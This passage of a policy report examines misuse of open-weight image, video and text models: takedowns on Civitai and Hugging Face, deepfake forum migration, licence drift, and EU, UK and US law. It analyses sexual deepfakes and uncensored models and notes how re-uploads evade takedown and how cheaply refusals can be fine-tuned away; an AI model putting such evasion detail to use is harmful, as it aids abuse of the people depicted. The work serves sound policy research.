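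Staged releases so far have given developers time to test a model and, while they host it, the power to restrict or withdraw it, but there isn't enough evidence to show that staging an open-weight release leads to less misuse than releasing the model all at once. GPT-2's staged release had no all-at-once release to compare it with, OpenAI went ahead with releasing gpt-oss after testing it, and none of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported staging. Staging also burdens small developers and academics more than large companies, relative to their resources.

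Nobody can reverse the final step of a staged release, so staging helps only if the developer finds the problem before then. Some problems take much longer to find than a beta test lasts. LAION-5B, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.x, contained child sexual abuse material, but researchers did not discover this until December 2023, 16 months after the model's release. The dataset's creators published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then the models trained on the original had been public for almost two years, and people still use them.

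## Before-and-after evidence on takedowns by model hosts

A host can still take a model down after its developer has lost control of the weights. In 2025, Civitai deleted tens of thousands of models of real people, and MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed. Researchers and journalists have since tried to find out where the models and their users went.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

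Civitai introduced stricter content requirements on 23 April 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. In May it announced a ban on models made to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company partly blamed the ban on new AI laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai had also come under growing pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle a website's card payments.

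Civitai's earlier rule had banned only sexual images of real people, so an adapter with an innocent description could stay. Under the new rule, moderators no longer had to guess what an adapter was for. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the ban covered all of the roughly 35,000 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues had studied. Wagner and Cetinic later listed at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted.

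Users had time to prepare. They began organising an archive earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that payment processors were forcing it to change its rules. The original uploaders also had a short period between the announcement of the ban and the first deletions. In July, a reporter checked Wagner and Cetinic's list against an index the archivists had built and found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

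About 10% of the deleted models were on one other host within about two months. The share that survived somewhere was probably higher, since hundreds of people were still finding and re-uploading models, and some may have used other hosts. Archivists also probably saved the popular models first. If so, the 10% would account for much more than 10% of past use, but nobody has published the download figures needed to check this.

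The re-uploads were harder to find than the originals because archivists gave them uninformative names. A person who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity would not see them and would need to know about the separate index. 404 Media had predicted in May that the ban would hamper the making of such images "at least temporarily", and this extra step is one way the ban could have done so.

### New uploads and the move to an archive

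The *Monet* census of harmful image models, which covers a longer period, recorded its largest monthly increase in April 2025. Of the models dated to that month, 62% were in the archive that publishes no content policy, and 79% of those arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules. These percentages and Civitai's own total for the month imply that at least 577 harmful models reached the archive that day.

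Wang and colleagues describe this as a mass migration and suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of platform. The timing makes a link with the rules very likely. However, every model in the archive is a copy from another site, and so many arrivals on one day look more like a bulk import than hundreds of developers deciding to move. Copying a model also leaves the original in place. The archive listed Civitai as a source for 5,728 of its harmful models, and Civitai had removed only 997 of them by the time of the study, so the archive was a backup for the other 83%.

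The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but these counts can't establish that the rules failed. About 73% of the models in the census had a label for sexualised poses or similar content, which Civitai's policy did not restrict, so the ban on depicting real people could have worked perfectly and barely changed the total. Wang and colleagues also dated the models from their listings, so any model that Civitai deleted before they collected their data would be missing from the counts. And because the first rule change came in late April and the ban followed in May, neither month falls entirely before or after the changes.

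The census counted only 935 models of real people, compared with 34,439 on Civitai before the ban. This low count is a better indication of the ban's effect. Differences in search methods probably can't explain a 37-fold gap. The ban seems to have made openly advertised models much rarer, but it did much less to stop committed users. Members of the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, for example, relied on an archive of deleted models.

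The archive mainly provides descriptions and links to files hosted elsewhere, many of them on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the Hugging Face files to 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one, and only 12% carried Hugging Face's label for adult content. Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a repository if they can't tell what is in it.

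Hugging Face could find many of these files without waiting for reports. An unchanged copy has the same hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) as the original, and the list that Wagner and Cetinic gave the reporter included the deleted models' hashes. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share hashes. This would work well for image adapters, which archivists mostly copy unchanged, but badly for text models, because compressing a model changes its hash.

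### Deepfake forums after MrDeepfakes closed

The closure of MrDeepfakes is useful evidence on substitution, because researchers could watch the places where its users might go. It does not test the removal of models, because the site distributed finished deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other websites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. Two were pornographic sites with sections for deepfakes or AI-generated content. The third was an anonymous message board with a section for sexual requests. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes.

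The study used a method called synthetic control, which estimates how busy a section would have been if nothing had happened. It combines other sections of the same site into a weighted average:

ŷₜ = w₁x₁ₜ + w₂x₂ₜ + … + wₙxₙₜ

Here ŷₜ is the estimated number of posts in week t, and each x is the number in one of the site's other pornographic sections. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers choose them so that ŷ matches the number of posts in the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. Any gap between ŷ and the actual number after the event is the estimated effect.

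To see whether a gap could have arisen by chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the event had affected that section instead. They then ranked all 27 sections by how much their gaps had grown. If the deepfake section ranks first, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Section | Posts per week above or below the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
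| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |
| Message board, requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The message board had so few sections to compare that the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. The number of new contributors also rose, by about 111 a week on Site A and 11 a week in Site B's AI-generated section. The fall in celebrity posts on Site B could be due to chance, or to users avoiding a tag that might attract attention.

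Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity both moved and grew. They infer growth because each of the three sites had more activity in the study year than MrDeepfakes had in its seven years. That shows that MrDeepfakes was a fairly small part of the whole, but not that the total rose after it closed. Weekly rates are more informative. MrDeepfakes averaged about 134 posts a week over its lifetime (48,734 in total), while weekly posts on Site A alone rose by more than five times that average. Even if MrDeepfakes had been five times as busy at the end as on average, its users could not account for the whole increase on Site A, assuming that posts on the two sites are roughly comparable.

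The cause of the increase is much harder to identify. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers the publication of intimate images without consent, on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. The researchers treat the two as a single event because they can't separate their effects. Activity on Site A had already begun to rise in mid-March, around a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the start date back to that deadline, the average gap was about the same, at 763 posts a week. The message board had also been offline from 14 to 25 April after a separate incident.

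The method also assumes that posts in the deepfake sections would otherwise have kept following the trend in the site's ordinary pornography sections. That is doubtful for 2025, when AI tools were improving quickly and would probably have increased deepfake posts anyway. Civitai's ban also came in the same weeks. Some of the extra requests on the message board may have come from people who could no longer easily find a model and asked someone else to make the image. If so, the rise in requests would partly reflect that the ban had made it harder for them to make images themselves.

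The study is therefore good evidence that deepfake activity did not fall on these three sites, but weak evidence that the closure or the law made it rise. There was also very little enforcement to study, since the researchers found no sign that any of the sites were taking deepfakes down.

Closing a site doesn't immediately remove all traces of it. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for deepfakes of members of national parliaments in the European Union. Google still returned 47 records from one prolific deepfake site more than a month after authorities seized it. A dead search link does less harm than a working page, but it can still connect a person's name with sexual deepfakes.

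### People who use tools in a browser

Forum members who post deepfakes are probably among the most determined users. People who only want to try something once may behave differently, and many of them never download a model. Hugging Face also hosts small applications, called Spaces, that run a model in the browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European organisation AI Forensics, examined these applications in three ways.

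They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task in June 2026 and had a language model review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for sexual content, and none checked user input. The researchers then asked the models behind the nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, without trying to get around safeguards, and seven did so.

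Finally, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. But it could overstate the share of users. They kept no identifying information, so one person who rephrased a failed request ten times would count ten times. Some of the pictures may also have shown people who don't exist. The experiment is still unusually direct evidence of what people try to do with an ordinary tool when they think nobody is watching.

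Taking down a hosted application, such as a Space, can achieve more than taking down a downloadable model. When Hugging Face runs the application, it can block a request or switch the application off, and users have no copy. Someone who relied on a free browser tool would then have to find another or learn to run a model at home. Many might give up, but other websites offer similar tools, and no study has followed these users after a Space closed.

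The host could also find the offending applications by testing them. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically identified Spaces able to produce such images, according to the study's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the original findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the country's media regulator (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026).

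### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, but it doesn't expressly prohibit models of real people. This rule is narrower than Civitai's and harder to apply to an adapter that can produce both ordinary portraits and sexual images.

The company has at times left up models that plainly broke the rule. In July 2025, the news site Transformer found dozens of adapters on Hugging Face with explicit names, made for sexual images of female celebrities. One, made to produce a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been available for almost five months. Just a few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of this material, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. After the journalists sent links, Hugging Face removed some of the models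 but not others, and it did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Because so few accounts appeared responsible for so much of the material, the failure to act on them is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the survival of a few obscure files.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that rules against sexual content involving minors work better than other content rules, even though hosts have strong legal and commercial reasons to enforce them. Wang and colleagues labelled 1,105 models in their census as offering minors in sexual contexts, more than they found for real people, although five of the seven hosts with published policies forbid or restrict such content. Many of these models may depict drawn characters. Counts of the remaining models don't show how many the hosts removed, so enforcement may still be stricter here than for other kinds of content.

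Takedown decisions about uncensored text models appear to depend on how the maker describes them. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that its maker had any of those purposes. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that another version by the same maker, also without refusals, was still available to anyone who accepted its conditions. So was a different account's GLM-5.3 derivative, which was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity".

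The removal was at most a small obstacle to misuse. The maker's tests suggested that the remaining version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, so anyone who wanted the deleted model could have used that version instead without leaving the site. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed one model and not the others, and got no answer. If the company judges models by their descriptions, makers can avoid removal by changing a name. Banning every model without refusals would prevent this, but it would also remove models that people use for fiction, research and defence.

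These decisions may soon belong to a new owner. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and says that Nvidia's resources can help improve safety, but he gives no details about moderation. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), so the change of ownership can't explain anything Hugging Face did in 2026. In the longer run, a host with a rich owner could afford much better moderation, but payment processors might have less power over it than they had over Civitai.

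### Why deleting repositories removes fewer models

The deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5's original page on Hugging Face broke thousands of references, but popular re-uploads took its place. For most users, the loss probably meant changing an address in their software.

The census by 10a Labs allows a rough calculation for uncensored text models. The table gives the share of its 11,635 originals and repackaged copies that would disappear if Hugging Face deleted different groups:

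| Repositories deleted | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All originals | 3,471 | 30% |
| Originals by the 22 most prolific makers | About 1,076 | 9% |
| Copies by the three largest repackagers | 4,205 | 36% |
| All originals and those three repackagers' copies | 7,676 | 66% |

Deleting the three repackagers' copies would remove the most repositories per account, about 1,400, compared with about 49 for each of the 22 makers. But a model stays on the host until its last copy is deleted, so removing many repositories doesn't necessarily remove many models.

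Suppose a host has seven repositories containing three uncensored models. The first model has an original and three copies, two of them by a large repackager. The second has an original and one copy, by the same repackager. The third has only an original. Deleting all three originals removes 43% of the repositories but only one of the three models. Deleting the repackager's three copies instead also removes 43% of the repositories, but all three models remain. Doing both removes 86% of the repositories and two of the models.

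Deleting the three repackagers' 4,205 copies would leave every model available as long as its original stayed up. Many models would be less convenient to use, because users would have to compress the files themselves or wait for someone else to do it. Deleting all the originals would remove only the models that nobody had copied. Those are probably the least popular, so the share of use lost would be smaller than the share of models lost. Deleting the originals would also make further modification harder, since people seldom build on compressed copies.

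Copying also protects a model against moderators who find most repositories but not all of them. If a host deletes each repository with probability r, independently of the others, a model with c copies besides the original disappears with probability:

P = rᶜ⁺¹

| Copies besides the original | Host deletes half | Host deletes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 35% |

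Original models have between two and three copies on average, but those of the most copied maker have about nine each. If a host deleted 90% of all repositories, about two-thirds of that maker's models would therefore still be available somewhere on the site.

In practice, deletions need not be independent, because a moderator who finds one copy can use the model tree to find its declared parent and the parent's other copies, and then delete them all. This would work for most of the uncensored text models in the census, because most repackagers name the model they compressed. It would work less well if repackagers responded by no longer naming the parent. It also wouldn't reach copies in Ollama's registry or on people's own computers, and anyone who has one of those copies could upload the model again.

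When one of the three large repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, its 936 copies went too. 10a Labs says these models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Researchers could still count them, because the census recorded the repositories before they went. If most of the models had other copies when the repackager disappeared, or gained them within weeks, the removal would have done little more than make users search for them.

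## Licences and legal duties: what the records show

A model's licence can forbid harmful uses and give a host a reason to remove a derivative that breaks the terms. This works along a whole lineage only if everyone who modifies and republishes the model passes the restrictions on.

### How a restriction passes to a derivative

MIT and Apache 2.0 are general software licences with no limits on use. Alibaba released Qwen3 and its Wan 2.1 video model under Apache 2.0, so an abusive derivative of either may break the law or a host's rules, but it doesn't breach a use restriction in the licence. Meta wrote its own licences for Llama. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.x and SDXL under versions of the RAIL (Responsible AI Licence), which combines free access with a list of banned uses.

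| Licence | Limits on use | What a redistributor must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | The copyright and permission notice |
| Apache 2.0 | None | The licence text, existing notices and a statement that files have changed |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's acceptable use policy, plus separate permission for the very largest companies | A copy of Meta's agreement, which includes the policy |
| RAIL, as used for Stable Diffusion 1.x | A list of banned uses, including harassment and the exploitation of minors | The same bans, as binding terms in the derivative's own licence |

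The Llama and RAIL licences pass restrictions on in slightly different ways. Someone who modifies a Llama model gives the next person Meta's agreement, while someone who modifies a RAIL-licensed model can write a new licence, as long as they repeat the bans in it and tell later users about them.

In both cases, passing on the licence terms depends on the modifier. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and publishes it with an MIT label, the label doesn't cancel Meta's terms, because the modifier can't give away rights that belong to Meta. But the next user sees only the MIT label and may never learn that Meta's terms exist.

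Some licences restrict modification as well as use. The Llama 3.2 policy forbids deliberately removing safety measures, so making an uncensored version seems to breach it directly.

### How often the restrictions disappear

Laufer and colleagues compared the declared licences of parent and child models in 320,065 pairs on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. Google's Gemma licence requires redistributors to pass on a copy of its terms, which restrict sexually explicit content, yet when a child model replaced that licence, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

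The researchers then ordered the 20 most common licences to fit the direction of the changes as closely as possible. The Gemma and Llama licences came near the start, and 84% of changes ran from an earlier licence to a later one. A later licence is not always looser, so this figure does not measure how many changes loosened the terms. For example, MIT comes before Apache 2.0, although neither restricts use, and Apache 2.0 comes before a non-commercial licence. The ordering was also fitted to the same changes it describes. The data show a clear drift away from restrictive licences, but the share of changes that breached a parent model's terms is unknown.

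Restrictions are even less likely to survive when someone builds a model into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) looked at licences written for machine learning, which often ban uses such as surveillance. Only 4.2% of the steps from a model with such a licence led to an application that also had one.

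These figures probably overstate how many developers broke the rules. An application's licence usually covers its own code. If the program downloads a Llama model when someone first runs it, the programmer can put the code under MIT while Meta's terms continue to apply to the model. The problem is clearer when the project includes the model's files and offers everything under MIT. In either case, a user who reads only the application's licence won't see Meta's restrictions, so the figures are better evidence that information about the restrictions is being lost than that developers are breaching them.

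Hosts could fix much of this automatically, because they already hold the parent's licence and the child's. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub show the upstream licence next to the downstream one and warn when they conflict. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that applies almost 200 licence clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in applications. The same check wouldn't work for models with no declared parent, and correcting the licence on an uncensored model's page wouldn't change how the model behaves.

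### How much misuse the restrictions cover

Longpre and colleagues recorded the licences of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and weighted them by downloads. These are the shares for 2025:

| Terms | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Open use | 55.1% |
| No documented licence | 31.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 9.7% |
| Attribution required | 3.0% |

The share under acceptable use policies has fallen by a third since 2023, when it was 14.5%. Gating, a separate measure, covered 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Users had to accept conditions for 2.4% of downloads, and for the other 1.2% they also had to share information about themselves.

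By this count, acceptable use policies cover about a tenth of downloads. The share of misused models they cover is different and varies by model type. Llama and Gemma together account for roughly 40% of uncensored text repositories. Most of the harmful image models in the *Monet* census descend from Stable Diffusion releases under RAIL licences. Wan, the leading source of deepfake videos, has no use restrictions.

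Image models are the best test of use restrictions because the terms have covered most of the lineage from the beginning. The restrictions evidently did not prevent a large supply of abusive derivatives. There might have been even more without them, but there is no comparable unrestricted release to compare against.

Video models allow a rough comparison. Kamachee and colleagues found that the licences of five of their ten video families mention NCII, in anything from a single sentence to two full sections. Adding up their Reddit search results for each group gives:

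| Licence | Share of hits in sexual forums | Share of hits in general forums | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions NCII (five families) | 58.7% | 56.4% | 1.04 |
| Doesn't mention NCII (five families) | 41.4% | 43.6% | 0.95 |

The two groups are about equally represented in sexual content relative to their popularity. This comparison shows no sign of a large effect, but it could miss a modest one because a single family dominates each group (Stable Video Diffusion in the first and Wan in the second).

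### Enforcement against misuse

There appears to be no public case of a developer suing someone for abusing an open-weight model in breach of its licence. Kamachee and colleagues call licence terms against misuse "effectively unenforceable" once the weights are open. Laufer and colleagues suggest that, among people who modify models, a preference for openness outweighs any fear of legal action.

Authorities and companies have also used other legal routes against AI misuse. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites under California's unfair-competition law. In December 2024 Microsoft sued people who had used stolen customer credentials to get round the safeguards on its hosted AI service. Microsoft had records of what those people did on its servers, but a developer has no such records when someone runs downloaded weights at home, so it would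 rarely know that anyone had breached the licence, or who.

Developers also have little reason to sue. A sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts, who is not a party to the licence and generally can't enforce it. The developer can, but suing would cost it money and draw attention to what its model can do.

### Whether weights can be licensed at all

A licence permits acts that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. If nobody owns rights in a model's weights, users don't need that permission, and the licence's conditions become largely unenforceable.

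Software licences usually rest on copyright, which may not cover model weights. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture. Engineers choose the training data and the model's design, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. One could argue that the engineers' choices are creative enough, much as a photographer's are, but no court appears to have settled the question. European law also protects some databases that took substantial investment to compile, but it is doubtful whether weights qualify.

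A developer without a copyright claim can still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks to accept Meta's terms has probably made a contract with Meta, while someone who downloads an ungated copy from a repackager may not have agreed to any terms. Few downloads come from gated models, so developers seldom have good evidence that a user accepted their terms.

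Licences still influence people and companies with something to lose. A company that sells a product is easy to identify and sue, and it would usually rather follow a licence that may not be enforceable than pay to test it in court. Sites that host models behave similarly. In June 2024 Civitai temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it thought Stability AI's new licence was unclear, and Stability AI revised the licence the following month. The dispute was about commercial terms, not misuse, but it shows that a licence can change what a large host offers within days.

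A developer can also ask for a takedown without proving in court that it owns a copyright. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that helped people download the leaked LLaMA weights, and GitHub disabled it. Hosts have a good reason to comply, because American law protects them from liability for their users' infringements if they act on such notices. Developers could send similar notices about derivatives that break their use restrictions. Copies elsewhere would survive, as they do after other takedowns, and an uploader could dispute the notice.

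Licences are therefore most useful against businesses and as grounds for hosts to remove models. They do very little to stop misuse by an anonymous person with a copy on a home computer.

### Where the law places duties

Public law doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. Four sets of rules matter most here, and they reach different people along a lineage:

| Rule | Developer | Modifier | Host | User |
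|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with fewer duties for open-source models | Only after very extensive retraining | No | No |
| EU ban on systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Yes, if misuse is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Yes, if the activity is commercial | Unclear for stored files | Mainly professional users |
| UK offence for child abuse image generators, as introduced in 2025 | Only for a tool made for that purpose | Yes, for adapting a model to that purpose | Possibly, as a supplier | Yes, for possession |
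| US Take It Down Act | No | No | Yes for images, no for models | Yes, for publishing or threatening to publish |

### The EU threshold for modifiers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that supply the EU market even if they have no base there, so it covers Alibaba and Meta as well as Mistral.

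Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

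A developer can lose this exemption by restricting how its model is used. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a licence isn't free and open-source if it excludes commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's does. The guidelines do allow narrow restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights.

The same guidelines explain when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. This happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which for Qwen3-8B gives:

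original training = 6 × 8.2 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

threshold = one third of that ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Now suppose someone removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning all of its weights on 100 million tokens, which would be a generous amount for that purpose:

modification = 6 × 8.2 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

The fine-tune would have to be 120,000 times larger to reach the threshold. If a rented processor carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $4 an hour, the fine-tune costs about $14, and reaching the threshold would cost about $1.6 million. When a modifier can't find out how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations instead, which is still nearly 7,000 times the size of the fine-tune.

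Adapters usually take less computing than a full fine-tune, and merging and quantization take almost none, so the threshold excludes nearly everyone who makes or repackages uncensored models. The amount of computing used for a change is a reasonable basis for deciding who should write technical documentation, but a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have duties only for the modification, not for the original model.

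### The EU ban on systems for sexual deepfakes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices, so the ban also covers systems whose weights are published.

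A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if three conditions hold together:

- The prohibited output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or features.
- A user can get that output "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The provider hasn't put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

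The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. These should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently less likely. Few developers of open video models have published evidence that they meet this standard.

How far the ban reaches original developers will depend on what counts as a significant modification. Switching off a separate filter takes almost no skill, so a developer that relied only on such a filter would be in a weak legal position. Training a new adapter on hundreds of pictures looks more like a significant change. Most users do something in between. They download an adapter that somebody else has made and load it into an ordinary application. If that doesn't count as significant, the developer of a popular image model could be responsible for what a large library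 of other people's adapters makes easy. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) announced draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

If someone strips the safeguards from an open model, the result counts as a new system for which that person is responsible, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). AlgorithmWatch had warned lawmakers against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, saying this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies.

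However, the Act's duties may not apply to many people who modify models, because of two definitions. The Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs something like a user interface. A website that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system, but an adapter file on its own may not be. The Act also defines supplying the market as part of a commercial activity, even when the product is free. That should cover someone who sells custom models on commission, but perhaps not a hobbyist who shares them for free.

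Private users are largely outside the ban too. It prohibits use only when someone deliberately produces the banned material, and the Act exempts purely personal and non-professional activity from users' obligations. A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate at home would probably fall under criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of such images by June 2027.

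The legal position of model hosts is uncertain. A host that only stores someone else's files is not obviously the provider of a system, though it is closer to being one when it runs the application on its own computers, as Hugging Face does with Spaces. Hosts also have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They must let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about it and leave it up. On the day the ban began, the Commission used that law to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps, but none of the four is primarily a host for AI models.

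Providers face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized ones. An undressing service with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, which might not deter it if it is profitable.

National authorities will do much of the enforcement, together with the Commission's AI Office. Köver cites a report that Germany's regulator received more than 40 new staff positions for all its work under the Act. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the biggest undressing sites were still online on the first day. That count is a useful baseline for judging the ban later, but the first day is too early to tell whether it will work.

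### British and American criminal law

In February 2025 the UK government introduced an offence aimed directly at tools, as part of its Crime and Policing Bill. As introduced, the offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply an image generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Its definition of an image generator includes electronic information as well as programs, so it seems to include adapter files. The offence also applies whether or not the activity is commercial. In these respects it fits the way people share image models better than the EU ban does.

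The offence does not cover general-purpose models. Stable Diffusion can produce illegal images, but Stability AI did not make it for that purpose, so liability would fall on whoever adapted it and on people who keep or pass on the adapted version. A host could be covered as a supplier, although much would depend on what it knew about the file. Developers may also commit a crime by testing whether a model can produce such images. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out these tests.

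The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, regulates images, not the models that make them. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

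The Act would require a host like Civitai, which shows users' pictures as well as their models, to take down a sexual deepfake posted as a sample of an adapter's output. It doesn't require the host to take down the adapter that produced the picture, so the person depicted could report every new picture but would have no right under the Act to get the adapter removed.

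## What concentrated lineages imply for release policy

About 60% of uncensored text repositories descend from Qwen or Llama, and a detector attributed two-thirds of the deepfake videos on one message board to Wan. Figures like these suggest that legal duties on a few developers could prevent much of the misuse. That argument depends on four claims:

- Most misuse relies on models descended from a few base models.
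- The developers of those base models can make the descendants harder to misuse.
- People who find one model harder to misuse won't simply switch to another.
- Governments can make the developers act.

Kamachee and colleagues apply a version of this argument to video models. They hold a developer partly responsible for foreseeable harm if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual content, then publishes the weights without adding adequate safeguards. They don't want to prohibit powerful open-weight models, which they value for safety research and for spreading power more widely.

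### How much misuse a duty could reach

A new duty would apply only to a developer's future models, but a family's share of misuse also includes misuse of its older models. Suppose a family accounts for 30% of misuse when its developer begins adding safeguards. If half of that misuse has moved to the new models a year later, the safeguards cover 15% of all misuse. They cover more as people abandon the older checkpoints, which probably happens faster with text models than with image models, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 has stayed in use for so long.

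The families that lead in misuse often lead in ordinary use too, as Wan does on Civitai. A safeguard in such a model could affect a great deal of misuse, but if it made the model worse, most of the harm would fall on legitimate users. A rule aimed at one named family would soon be out of date, because misuse would shift with users to the next popular model. The lead in new text derivatives passed from Mistral to Meta to Qwen in about two years. A duty would therefore work better if it applied to any developer whose models pass some level of capability or popularity.

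Many of the leading developers are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open-weight models, and Chinese companies made all four. Western law can still apply to them, since the EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that supply the EU market. But a regulator has little power over a company with no assets or business in its territory, and fining a developer doesn't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

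Governments have much more control over hosted models than over open-weight ones, because a developer can switch off a hosted model but can't switch off weights on other people's computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give foreigners access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

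Jurisdiction is less of an obstacle for image models. Stability AI is British and Black Forest Labs is German, and their two model families produced about 58% of the deepfake images on the board that Cui and colleagues studied. However, most modifiers in the SDXL line now build on fine-tunes by other developers, so a duty limited to the original companies would miss much of the current activity.

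### Putting numbers into the formula

Suppose a safeguard reaches 30% of misuse and stops half of it, and half of the misuse it stops resumes elsewhere:

reduction = 30% × 50% × (1 − 50%) = 7.5%

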